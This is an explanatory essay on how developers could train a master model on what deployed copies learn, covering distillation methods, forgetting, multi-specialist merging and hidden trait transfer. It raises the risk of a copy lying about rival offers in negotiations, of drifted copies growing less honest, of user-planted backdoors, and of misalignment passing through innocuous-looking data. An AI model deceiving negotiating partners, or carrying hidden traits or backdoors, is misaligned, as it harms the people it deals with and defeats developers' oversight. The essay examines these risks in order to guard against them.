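Some skills may be impossible to pass on through notes. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one tries to play, writes notes for the next student and leaves. He argues that no notes, however good, would let a student at the end of the line play well on the first try. If many jobs require such skills, the developer will have to train the master on some of its copies' experience.

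### Three routes into the weights

The most direct method is to fine-tune the master on a copy's logs. *Productionizing self-distillation methods*, by Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, lists the useful feedback in such logs: retries, corrected tool calls, edits that users accept, and messages in which users clarify what they meant. But the copy wrote much of the log, and if its weights never changed, the master would have written much the same text.

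Training a model on its own text can make it worse. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post by an AI company, describes fine-tuning the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on its own answers to a broad set of prompts. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation. Although a model in principle has nothing to learn from its own output, each batch of training text is a small sample that differs by chance from what the model usually writes, so it moves the weights a little. The rest of the text then no longer matches the changed model, and errors build up. Whatever the cause, the developer should probably pick out the parts of the bank copy's logs where it learned something, such as an engineer's correction or the repair that finally worked, to train the master on.

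If the copy trained on the job, the developer can instead train the master to imitate it, which is called distillation. The developer could also make the copy the new master, but the new master would then have every change that six months of work had made to that copy, and nothing from the other 999. Distillation lets the developer choose the prompts on which the master imitates the copy, although unwanted traits can still transfer.

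The remaining route is context distillation. The teacher is the master with the copy's notes in its context. The student is the master without the notes, and it learns to answer as if it had read them. The developer needs only the old copy's files, which people can check before training begins.

### Measuring the distance between student and teacher

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Distillation changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two versions. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, then

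forward KL = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

reverse KL = Σ q(v) × ln[q(v) / p(v)]

In the example,

forward KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 ≈ 0.184

reverse KL = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.224 + 0.277 + 0.139 ≈ 0.192

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. They are close here, but they can differ a lot. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.001, that token adds 0.46 to the forward KL and almost nothing to the reverse KL. Swapping the two probabilities swaps these contributions. So forward KL mainly penalizes a student for missing outputs the teacher would produce, and reverse KL mainly penalizes it for producing outputs the teacher wouldn't.

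Reverse KL barely penalizes the master for leaving out a new fact, such as the name LEDGER7, because the master has never seen it and would almost never write it. Thinking Machines therefore recommends fine-tuning on text first, so that the master can produce the new tokens, and then using reverse KL to refine the behaviour.

A developer that has the teacher's text but not its probabilities can still reduce the forward KL by ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the student a penalty of −ln q(v) for each token v in the text. In the example, the average penalty is 0.986. Of this, 0.802 comes from the teacher's unpredictability, which the student can't change, and the remaining 0.184 is the forward KL.

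### Learning from the student's own mistakes

Distillation is off-policy when the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. The student then sees only the situations the teacher gets into. Suppose the experienced bank copy always checks which modules read a file before changing it. The records of its later work will contain no examples of recovering from a failure that this check prevents. If the student skips the check once, it is in a situation it never saw in training and is more likely to make another mistake. If the student had even a 1% chance at each step of doing something the teacher never does, it would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of doing so at least once in a 200-step job.

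On-policy distillation has the student write the text:

1. The student answers a prompt in its own way, mistakes included.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, for each token, the probability it would have given that token after everything the student had written so far.
3. Each token gets a score of ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.

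In the example, the student scores +0.56 for picking the first token and −0.69 for picking either of the others. Its average score is 0.4 × 0.56 − 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ −0.192. This is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising the average score is the same as lowering the reverse KL.

Thinking Machines compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. In one example, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. A larger model gives its worst scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It does not penalize the final answer, which was wrong but predictable from the words before it.

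Reinforcement learning also has the student write its own text, but it usually gives one score for a whole attempt. On-policy distillation scores every token, which takes much less compute. According to Qwen team figures that Thinking Machines cites, reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used on-policy distillation with more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

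In another experiment, closer to the developer's problem, Thinking Machines trained a copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach the original model. The original matched the copy in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with the 70 the copy had needed, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines interprets this to mean that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a strategy that works, which a student can skip. If this holds for office work, the master could learn in an afternoon how to do a job that took a copy months to figure out.

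The teacher's scores are not always reliable. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, points out that the teacher has to score text containing mistakes it would not have made. A low score also marks a token as bad without identifying a better one. The developer can fix the second problem by comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for many possible tokens at each step, not just the one the student generated. The developer can then use either forward or reverse KL on the student's own text.

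Microsoft AI (2026) objects to distillation more generally, arguing in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", because a model that acquires them by imitation is harder to steer. This seems a stronger reason against imitating another company's model than against learning from a copy of one's own, but the copy's skills may still be hard to steer once they are in the master.

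### Training notes into the master

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined context distillation with on-policy training. If x is the question, c is the notes and y is the student's answer, training minimizes

loss = average over the student's answers of (1/|y|) × Σ_t KL(student given x and y_<t ‖ teacher given c, x and y_<t)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and y_<t is everything the student wrote before token t. The KL here is the reverse version. Only the teacher ever sees the notes.

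A model wrote the notes by solving 30 problems and drawing general lessons from each one, without seeing the correct answers. Ye and colleagues repeated this many times, kept the set of notes that helped most on other problems, and trained a student for 50 steps. In Frozen Lake and Sokoban, two small puzzle games, the model had to work out some of the rules itself.

| Task | No notes | Notes in context | Notes trained in, off-policy | Notes trained in, on-policy |
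|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

The trained models did slightly better without the notes than the original did with them. Part of that advantage probably comes from practising on extra problems, and part from choosing the training snapshot that scored best on the test itself. But the models clearly kept most or all of the notes' benefit without them.

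The notes were much more useful than the records they were drawn from. When Ye and colleagues put the full solutions to earlier problems into the context, accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.1% to 70.5%, while notes based on those solutions raised it to 77.4%. Writing the notes can also introduce errors. One published note from the game Frozen Lake describes the holes as walls. This did little harm because the player has to avoid the holes anyway, but a reviewer should correct such a note before training.

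*When Context Returns* (2026) found that giving a model notes it has already been trained on can turn some of its correct answers into wrong ones, and proposes an extra training term to prevent this. The bank's new copy might have information about LEDGER7 in its weights and also the old note in its files, so the developer should test the new master with and without the notes.

### Catastrophic forgetting

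A model uses the same weights for many abilities, so training it on new material can unintentionally damage old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For a developer that wants to keep its master's behaviour, this is as serious as bad material in the logs, because a model can lose much of its safe behaviour this way, as happened in SafeAnchor's tests.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) aims to reduce forgetting by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer to it, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for that answer toward the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time when shown the expert's answer. When shown that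 answer, it also stayed closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 instead of 1.26. Smaller changes of this kind tend to cause less forgetting.

The researchers trained the model on three skills separately. They measured forgetting by the average score on six older benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, programming and instruction-following. In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy on the new skill and the second is the average on the older benchmarks.

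| Training method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then repair with the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught the new skills better than ordinary fine-tuning did and, on average, lost almost none of the old ones. But after chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it much further, to 35.3, but a developer might not accept even the smaller drop in a master that a thousand firms rely on. None of the six benchmarks measures whether a model's goals have changed.

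When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under self-distillation, but under ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill soon after starting the next. A developer adding a new trade to the master every month needs roughly this ability to keep earlier skills, although the experiment tested only three skills rather than a thousand.

The method also worked for facts. The researchers took about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model knew nothing about, and tested it on questions about them. It got every detail right 89% of the time after self-distillation, 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles alone. A model with the right article in its context scored 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation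 scored 98% and fine-tuning 80%. So the bank could expect a trained master to use a fact in situations the notes never mentioned, provided the bank could supply good questions and answers. When the teacher's context contained only the articles, the 89% fell to 75%.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It depends on the model learning well from examples in its context, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with fine-tuning. The trained models sometimes picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The experiments relied on good demonstrations, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. Applied Compute says it already uses self-distillation on records from working agents, but the company is describing its own product.

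The two studies differ on which teacher works best. Ye and colleagues got 53.9% on Sokoban with a frozen teacher and 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that using the current student as its own teacher was unstable, but they got their best results from a running average of the student's recent weights, which beat a frozen teacher. A developer that cares about drift has a reason to prefer a frozen teacher even if the student performs somewhat worse, because the frozen teacher can be the tested master, while a running average drifts with the student.

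### Using the original master to repair a trained one

On-policy distillation can also run in the opposite direction. After training a model on new material, the developer can use the original master as the teacher to restore the behaviour that the training damaged.

Thinking Machines tried this in October 2025 with an assistant for its own staff. It started with Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well but had never seen the company's internal documents. It fine-tuned the model on those documents. To limit forgetting, it sometimes mixed in general chat examples that the original model had written. Then it had the trained model answer general chat prompts while the original Qwen3-8B scored each token of the answers. This last stage used no company documents.

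| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after repair by the original | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered four of the six points of instruction-following that the 70/30 model had lost. The model kept all its new knowledge and gained five points on questions about the documents, perhaps because it had improved at answering questions in general. No mixture of documents and chat had fully preserved instruction-following by itself. Training only a LoRA adapter had not fully preserved it either, and the adapter also learned less. Thinking Machines suggests alternating the two stages, so that a model learns new material, recovers its old behaviour and then learns more.

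But Thinking Machines reports the repair only for the model with mild damage, and Shenfeld and colleagues had less success with the same technique. In their tests, it hardly affected the new skills but recovered only 45% to 81% of the average loss on the old benchmarks. After chemistry training, it raised the instruction-following score from 35.3 to 52.9, still far below the original 74.3. Preventing forgetting during training may be better than repairing it afterwards.

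A developer might hope to remove drift this way too, but choosing the prompts is difficult. If the original master corrects the hospitals' negotiator only on general chat, the negotiator may keep inventing rival offers when it deals with suppliers. If the original corrects it on supplier conversations, it will mark down the invented offers, but also a well-founded guess about a supplier's lowest price, because the original has no reason to make that guess. Training until the two models agreed about everything would have the same effect as a reset, but take longer and cost more. Giving the original the copy's checked notes while it scores might help, since it could then recognize which moves are based on real knowledge. The experiments didn't test this, and they restored instruction-following and general ability, not honesty or goals.

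### Leaving it to the next generation

Developers replace their models regularly, so a developer could leave the current master unchanged and add the copies' logs to the training data for its successor. Human knowledge has grown in a similar way, since people lose most of what they know when they die but write down and teach some of it first, and the next generation starts from there. If a million copies each worked for a week and the next model was trained on the best of that work, it could acquire extensive knowledge of many jobs, even though no copy's weights changed while it worked.

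Nathan Lambert argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that learning on the job, as Dwarkesh Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He expects a new type of AI to solve it eventually. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that laboratories spend money teaching models to use web browsers and spreadsheets before release. He suggests they wouldn't need to do this if they were close to building something that learned as people do. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports a broader argument from Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that agents have to keep updating because the world is too complex for any amount of training beforehand to cover.

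Passing logs between generations also has practical problems. If a model logs a wrong conclusion, a successor trained on that log may repeat it with confidence and make further mistakes based on it. It should help to train on checked results, such as repairs that passed the bank's tests, and to leave out the reasoning that led to them. Retraining from scratch is expensive, as a commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* notes, while updating an existing model brings back the problem of forgetting. The bank also will not want its private facts in a model that its competitors use.

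Training the master also involves a delay. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. A four-month delay hardly matters for a general method of tracing failures in old software, but it matters a lot for facts such as what a supplier conceded in March. The copy can keep such facts in its notes, so the case for updating its weights on the job rests mostly on skills that are specific to one firm and hard to write down, like a feel for how a particular supplier negotiates. Nobody has measured how much of a job's value comes from such skills. They may account for most of the value in some jobs, but probably very little in processing routine insurance claims.

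Some firms may not be able to afford such skills, even when they are valuable. Patel estimates that a large model runs efficiently only when it handles more than about 2,400 requests at once, so one person using a private set of weights might pay over 100 times as much as someone sharing a model. A large hospital chain could send its own model enough requests to run it efficiently, but a small clinic would need to use notes or an adapter on the shared master.

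Patel and Lambert may disagree less than they seem to. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks that missing learning abilities hold models back at ordinary jobs, and says GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he now expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI research has many measurable goals that models can train on. On that view, AI could advance quickly without learning on the job and still be a disappointing employee in the meantime.

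Waiting for the next generation gives a developer worried about drift months to screen the logs and time to test the new master fully before making any copies. Patel, by contrast, expects base models to update every day from millions of sessions, and he worries that users could plant backdoors, meaning hidden harmful behaviour that a particular input sets off. He suggests that governments inspect such developers monthly or quarterly instead of before each release. With quarterly inspections, a developer would already have deployed and replaced about 90 untested masters by the time an inspector arrived.

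## Combining many specialists into one model

A developer with a thousand copies can't keep everything the copies learned by training the master on one of them. Hanson doubted that anyone could easily merge minds that had adapted to different jobs. Many AI companies now test this regularly, because they build new models by training several specialists and distilling them all into one. The companies choose the specialists' tasks, so their results show how much skill can survive a merger under good conditions.

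### From game players to language models

Researchers first tried combining specialists on video games. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu and colleagues trained networks to play one Atari game each, then trained a single network to imitate up to ten of those networks. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov did much the same with eight games in *Actor-Mimic* (2015). During training, their student network chose the moves, and the expert networks supplied the moves they would have made in the same positions. This worked better than training the student on the experts' own games, and on-policy distillation has the same advantage for language models.

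*Distral* (2017), by Teh and colleagues, trains the specialists and a shared network at the same time. Each specialist earns rewards in its own task but receives a penalty when its choices differ from the shared network's, and the shared network learns to imitate all the specialists. A developer whose copies train on the job could use a similar penalty to slow their drift from the master, though it might also make unusual skills harder to learn.

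### One student, many teachers

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method that many language-model developers now use, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD):

1. The developer trains a general model and saves it. Every specialist starts from this checkpoint, and so does the student.
2. The developer trains one specialist for each domain, using whatever feedback suits it, such as running tests on code or checking the answers to mathematics problems. The specialists can train at the same time, and if one run fails, the others are unaffected.
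3. The developer freezes the specialists. The student then receives a prompt from one of the domains and writes an answer.
4. The system sends the answer to the specialist for that domain, which calculates its own probabilities for each token of the answer.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's. The next prompt may come from a different domain and go to a different specialist.

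If x is a prompt, d(x) is its domain and y is the student's answer, training minimizes

loss = average over prompts and answers of (1/|y|) × Σ_t KL(student given x and y_<t ‖ specialist d(x) given x and y_<t)

This is the reverse KL loss used in ordinary on-policy distillation, except that the teacher changes with the prompt. The specialists' predictions don't have to match, because only one specialist scores each answer.

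A vocabulary may contain about 200,000 tokens, so comparing every probability takes a lot of computing resources. Many systems compare only a list of the specialist's most likely tokens, but a simple version of this shortcut trains the student toward the wrong probabilities. Let p be the specialist's probability for a listed token and q the student's. The sum of q × ln(q/p) over the list is lowest when q = p/e, so training pushes the student to give each listed token about 37% of the specialist's probability and the rest of its probability to unlisted tokens. Ma and colleagues add p − q to each term, which moves the minimum to q = p. Other systems treat all the unlisted tokens as one extra token.

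### How much of the specialists' skill survives

Ma and colleagues trained three specialists from the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. They then measured how much of each specialist's improvement the student acquired:

share of gain = (student after − student before) / (specialist − student before)

The student acquired 91% of the gain in mathematics and 95% in each of the other two domains. The table compares this with other ways of combining the three skills in one model.

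| Method | Average share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes together | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

Training on one domain after another caused some forgetting, with mathematics scores declining while the model trained on software.

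The electronics company Xiaomi used MOPD on a much larger model, with 309 billion parameters. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with the best teacher for each test.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Fixing real software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Telecom customer support | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
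| Finding obscure information online | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student slightly surpassed its teacher in two of these tests. This may be partly because Xiaomi's standard method combines the specialists' scores with ordinary rewards for correct answers. But the student acquired only about a third of the search specialist's advantage, and it got worse at creative writing, where the best teacher available was its own earlier version. A developer therefore has to test all the abilities that matter before replacing a master, including those it didn't mean to change.

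Other companies have used more specialists. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten, according to Zhang. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes twelve. Three cover reasoning, five cover work with tools, and the other four cover instruction-following, human preferences, safety and abstention (declining to answer when the model doesn't know). *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists. Six learned by reinforcement learning, and the one for software engineering learned by imitating successful solutions.

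Solar Open 2's student model learned from the probabilities its specialists gave every token in the vocabulary, while Motif 3's learned only from the probability its specialists gave each token the student had written. Neither company added rewards for correct answers during consolidation. Upstage reasons that each specialist's probabilities already reflect the rewards it trained on, and accepts that the student will probably not surpass the specialists. Both companies mainly compare their finished models with other companies' models, which doesn't show how much of each specialist's skill the finished model kept.

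Combining the specialists takes fairly little compute once they exist. Only one specialist scores each answer, so the amount of scoring depends on the number of answers, not the number of specialists. Ma and colleagues had the specialists score finished answers while the student was still writing others, so scoring added almost no time. Memory is a bigger problem. Upstage couldn't fit twelve 250-billion-parameter specialists on its processors at once, so it kept one loaded, stored the others in ordinary memory, and grouped the answers by specialist to reduce swapping.

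### When one specialist drowns out the rest

Ma and colleagues' good results don't always carry over to other models. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction-following from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The largest model averaged 57.1 on six tests before consolidation and 58.4 after MOPD, while a student taught by the code specialist alone scored 58.5. At the other two sizes, MOPD also did no better than training with the best single teacher, so using all three specialists brought no overall benefit.

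Most of the loss was in mathematics. At the largest size, a student taught only by the mathematics specialist gained nearly all of that specialist's advantage. With three teachers and enough room for long answers, the student was no better at mathematics than before. The knowledge could therefore be transferred, but something about combining the teachers blocked it.

Li and colleagues found that the cause was the size of the feedback. Token scores varied much more in instruction-following than in mathematics. In the middle-sized model, instruction-following made up only about 1% of the tokens but supplied 94% of the initial gradient, which determines how training changes the weights.

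Their remedy, Domain-Normalized MOPD, multiplies each domain's scores by

w_d = (spread of scores in all domains together) / (spread of scores in domain d)

with w_d limited to between 0.25 and 4. If mathematics scores are half as spread out as the pooled scores, their influence doubles. If instruction-following scores are four times as spread out, they count for a quarter as much. This raised the largest model's average from 58.4 to 59.6 and helped the smaller ones by more than two points. Most of the improvement came from turning instruction-following down. Doubling the weight of mathematics without doing so brought about half the benefit in one model and very little in another.

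Two simpler methods still scored higher on the largest model. Fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers reached 62.6, and adding together the specialists' weight changes reached 60.5. The amounts of training differed, so the comparison isn't fair. Ma and colleagues found the opposite order, which suggests that the best method depends on the specialists and that a developer should try the simpler methods first.

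This kind of imbalance could be dangerous for a developer merging deployed copies. A copy that has drifted far from the master may assign very different probabilities to the student's tokens, which would make its feedback large. Without correction, the copies that drifted most might have the most influence on the next master.

### Specialists that have moved too far away

On-policy distillation also works badly when a specialist assigns low probability to the tokens the student is likely to write. One way to measure this is to list the 32 most likely next tokens for each model and count how many appear on both lists. If 24 do, the overlap is 75%. When overlap is low, the student mostly gets bad scores from the specialist and seldom writes the tokens that the specialist rates as more likely.

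*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six specialists that had changed a lot through large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The specialists covered instruction-following, visual perception, two kinds of business task and two kinds of reasoning. Their initial overlap with the student ranged from 69% to 86%. Ordinary MOPD recovered only 30% of the specialists' average gain. On business tasks that required tools, training lowered the student's score from 72.9 to 69.3, although the specialist scored 74.6.

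Their method recovered 91.3% before a final refinement stage. To find out which parts mattered, they removed or replaced one at a time.

| Part of the method | What it does | Gain recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the average of the original model and all six specialists | Raises overlap before training begins | 71.4% |
| Choose prompts on which the specialist beats the original model | Avoids prompts on which they already agree | 77.4% |
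| Return to prompts the student got wrong | Gives it more practice on its weaknesses | 85.3% |
| Give every specialist equal weight, however long its answers are | Prevents long answers from dominating | 60.7% |
| Add a frozen copy of the averaged model as another teacher | Preserves existing abilities | 60.8% |

Equal weighting mattered because answers on tool-based business tasks averaged about 5,400 tokens, compared with 1,100 on visual perception tasks. If every token counted equally and each domain had the same number of prompts, the business tasks would get about 30% of the total weight and perception about 6%. Yet the business tasks were the ones that got worse under ordinary MOPD, so more weight doesn't necessarily make a specialist's skill transfer better.

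The student learned far more with the frozen teacher than without it, even though the teacher limited how far the student moved from its starting point. A developer worried about drift could use the tested master as the frozen teacher instead of the averaged model, which already contains part of every copy's changes. Liang and colleagues note that Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers used an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher in areas that no specialist covered.

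After consolidation, the student was still worse at general reasoning than the specialist trained for it. Liang and colleagues averaged the two models' weights and trained the result for another ten updates, which raised the total share of the specialists' gains recovered to 97.0%. The whole process took 585 GPU-hours, or about 18 hours on their 32 GPUs, not counting the specialists' training. The specialists were on average only 3.6 points better than the original model, so recovering 97% of their gain meant an improvement of about 3.5 points.

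In a second experiment, on public models and data, the full method recovered 97.5% and ordinary MOPD recovered 71.0%. The starting overlap was low there too, so the result supports the method, but it also shows that overlap alone doesn't determine how badly ordinary MOPD will do.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, found that averaging can provide most of the improvement from combining specialists. They used five specialists that work with both images and text, in areas such as reading documents, operating software and understanding physical space. Their method, Uni-MOPD, begins by randomly removing some of each specialist's weight changes to reduce interference, then adds one fifth of the remaining changes to the original model. This raised the score from 58.1 to 67.6 with no further training. The original model needed 200 updates of MOPD to reach about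 the same score.

Another 50 updates raised the merged model's score to 69.8, compared with 70.9 for a hypothetical model that matched the best specialist in every domain. This training took 89 GPU-hours, or less than four hours on 24 GPUs. Two of the five specialists had trained on several domains, which probably made merging easier, but starting from the merged model also worked better in a separate test with four narrow specialists.

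Chang and colleagues found no benefit from more elaborate ways of balancing the domains. Removing three balancing mechanisms from a competing method raised its score from 68.5 to 69.0. Rescaling feedback by its spread had helped Li and colleagues, but Liang and colleagues found that it lowered the recovered gain from 91.3% to 78.8%. The same correction may therefore help with some sets of specialists and harm others.

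The choice of KL divergence also seems to depend on the setting. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model that learned from four specialists using forward KL. Chang and colleagues found that forward KL scored only 0.4 points below reverse KL, but Liang and colleagues found that it recovered less than half as much of the gain.

In Chang and colleagues' main experiment, test scores levelled off after about 50 updates, while the student's probabilities kept getting closer to the specialists'. A developer has good reason to stop once scores level off, because further imitation adds no measurable skill but might pass on more of the specialists' other habits.

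### When specialists disagree

Sending each prompt to only one specialist avoids direct disagreement during training, but the finished model still has to combine what it learned from each specialist. Motif 3's abstention specialist received a third of a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. A specialist that earns points only for correct answers gains no points by declining. When a user asks a difficult scientific question, the finished model has to select between these two behaviors.

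Liang and colleagues saw such a conflict in their refinement stage. When they moved the student closer to the general-reasoning specialist, its performance in another kind of reasoning fell from slightly above that domain's specialist to 96.6% of that specialist's level. Bringing that domain's specialist back as a teacher recovered most of the loss. With six specialists, someone can notice and fix such conflicts by hand, but a thousand copies would have too many pairs to handle this way.

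Including a safety specialist, as Solar Open 2 does, may not preserve honesty if the system sends each answer to a single teacher. The safety specialist would score only the answers to safety prompts. The hospitals' copy would still score answers about suppliers, and it might reward the student for inventing a rival offer. The developer would need a second teacher for those answers, or a rule that excludes prompts on which the copy behaves badly.

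Choosing a teacher for each prompt is also difficult. *MOPD-Router* (2026) notes that most systems rely on a domain label attached to the prompt. For deployed copies, the developer could use the firm the prompt came from as the label, which would usually pick the copy with the most relevant experience. Prompts that involve several jobs have no obvious teacher. Li and colleagues tried both averaging the specialists' probabilities and choosing a specialist based on the student's answer, but neither method improved results consistently.

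Some facts also conflict only because they come from different firms. One bank's LEDGER7 module may require four decimal places, while another bank's module of the same name requires two. A student that learned from both copies couldn't reliably apply the right rule unless the prompt identified the bank, so such facts are better left in each firm's notes.

### From a dozen specialists to a thousand copies

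The companies in these experiments decided what each specialist would learn, and in many domains they could check its answers automatically. Deployed copies learn from whatever their users give them, often without reliable feedback. The experiments also measured consolidation by test scores, so they don't show whether the student's goals stayed the same.

Some of the best techniques could make drift worse when applied to such copies. Liang and colleagues select prompts on which the specialist does better than the original model. If a developer scored negotiations by price, this selection would favour cases in which the hospitals' copy got a discount by lying, and the master would then practise on those cases. The developer could avoid this by having someone check how the copy got each result, but that takes much more work than comparing scores.

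Averaging may also keep the wrong changes when there are many copies. With six specialists and the original model, each specialist contributes a seventh of its weight changes, but with a thousand copies, each would contribute only about a thousandth. Changes shared by every copy would survive in full, while a change found only in the bank's copy would almost disappear. If similar pressures had made most of the copies less honest, the average could keep the dishonesty and lose the rare skills. Distillation might restore those skills afterwards, but nobody has published a test with anywhere near this many teachers.

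The computation may be less of an obstacle. Chang and colleagues used 25,600 prompts for five specialists, or 5,120 each. At the same rate, a thousand copies would need 5.12 million prompts and about 17,800 GPU-hours. A leading model would need many times more GPU-hours because theirs was small, but a large company could probably afford them. Storing a thousand full sets of weights for a model the size of Solar Open 2 would take about 500 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Storage would be a minor concern if the copies differed only in their adapters.

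The developer could also reduce the number of teachers by training one specialist for each trade on selected records from all the copies in that trade. Motif Technologies similarly grouped 13 kinds of automatically graded tasks into six training runs by combining closely related ones. A few dozen trade specialists would be much easier to test than a thousand copies. Liang and colleagues say they have extended their method to dozens of specialists inside their company, but that training long enough for the slowest domains becomes expensive. They haven't published results at that scale.

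Copies may also have started from different masters. For example, the bank's copy may have started in spring, before the developer released a new master. If the new master imitated that copy directly, it would also learn the spring master's weaknesses. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method, Δ-MOPD, that transfers only the difference between a specialist and the model it started from. The method subtracts the starting model's raw token scores from the specialist's and adds the difference to the initial scores of the model being trained. This could preserve the new master's improvements, but it can't separate experience from drift, because both arose after the copy started.

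Copies that started from the current master are simpler to merge. Ma and colleagues found that a common origin was critical for stable training, but it also helps a teacher's hidden traits pass to the student.

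## Hidden traits that pass from teacher to student

Suppose the developer distrusts how the hospitals' copy negotiates but likes its spreadsheets. The developer deletes every conversation with a supplier and trains the master only on the copy's formulas, which can't contain a lie about a rival's offer. Experiments with simpler traits suggest that the developer still can't count on the master to get better at spreadsheets and stay honest.

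In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from training data that has no visible connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the final version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

Researchers discovered this transfer of hidden traits by accident while studying emergent misalignment, according to Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*. A chatbot trained on flawed code had begun acting like an internet troll, and when the team asked it for random numbers, it kept choosing ones like 666 and 420. The team removed the provocative numbers and fine-tuned another model on the rest. That model also showed signs of misalignment.

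### Owls in the numbers

The main experiments follow the same steps, which Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* sets out:

1. The researchers choose a model. For the owl experiment, they used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.
2. They turn it into a teacher by instructing it to love owls. Fine-tuning it to prefer an animal also works.
3. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
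4. They discard any answer that isn't a list of one to ten whole numbers below 1,000 in the right format.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
6. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The researchers compared the student with the original model and with a student whose teacher hadn't been told to love anything. The second comparison matters because fine-tuning on numbers might by itself change which animals a model mentions.

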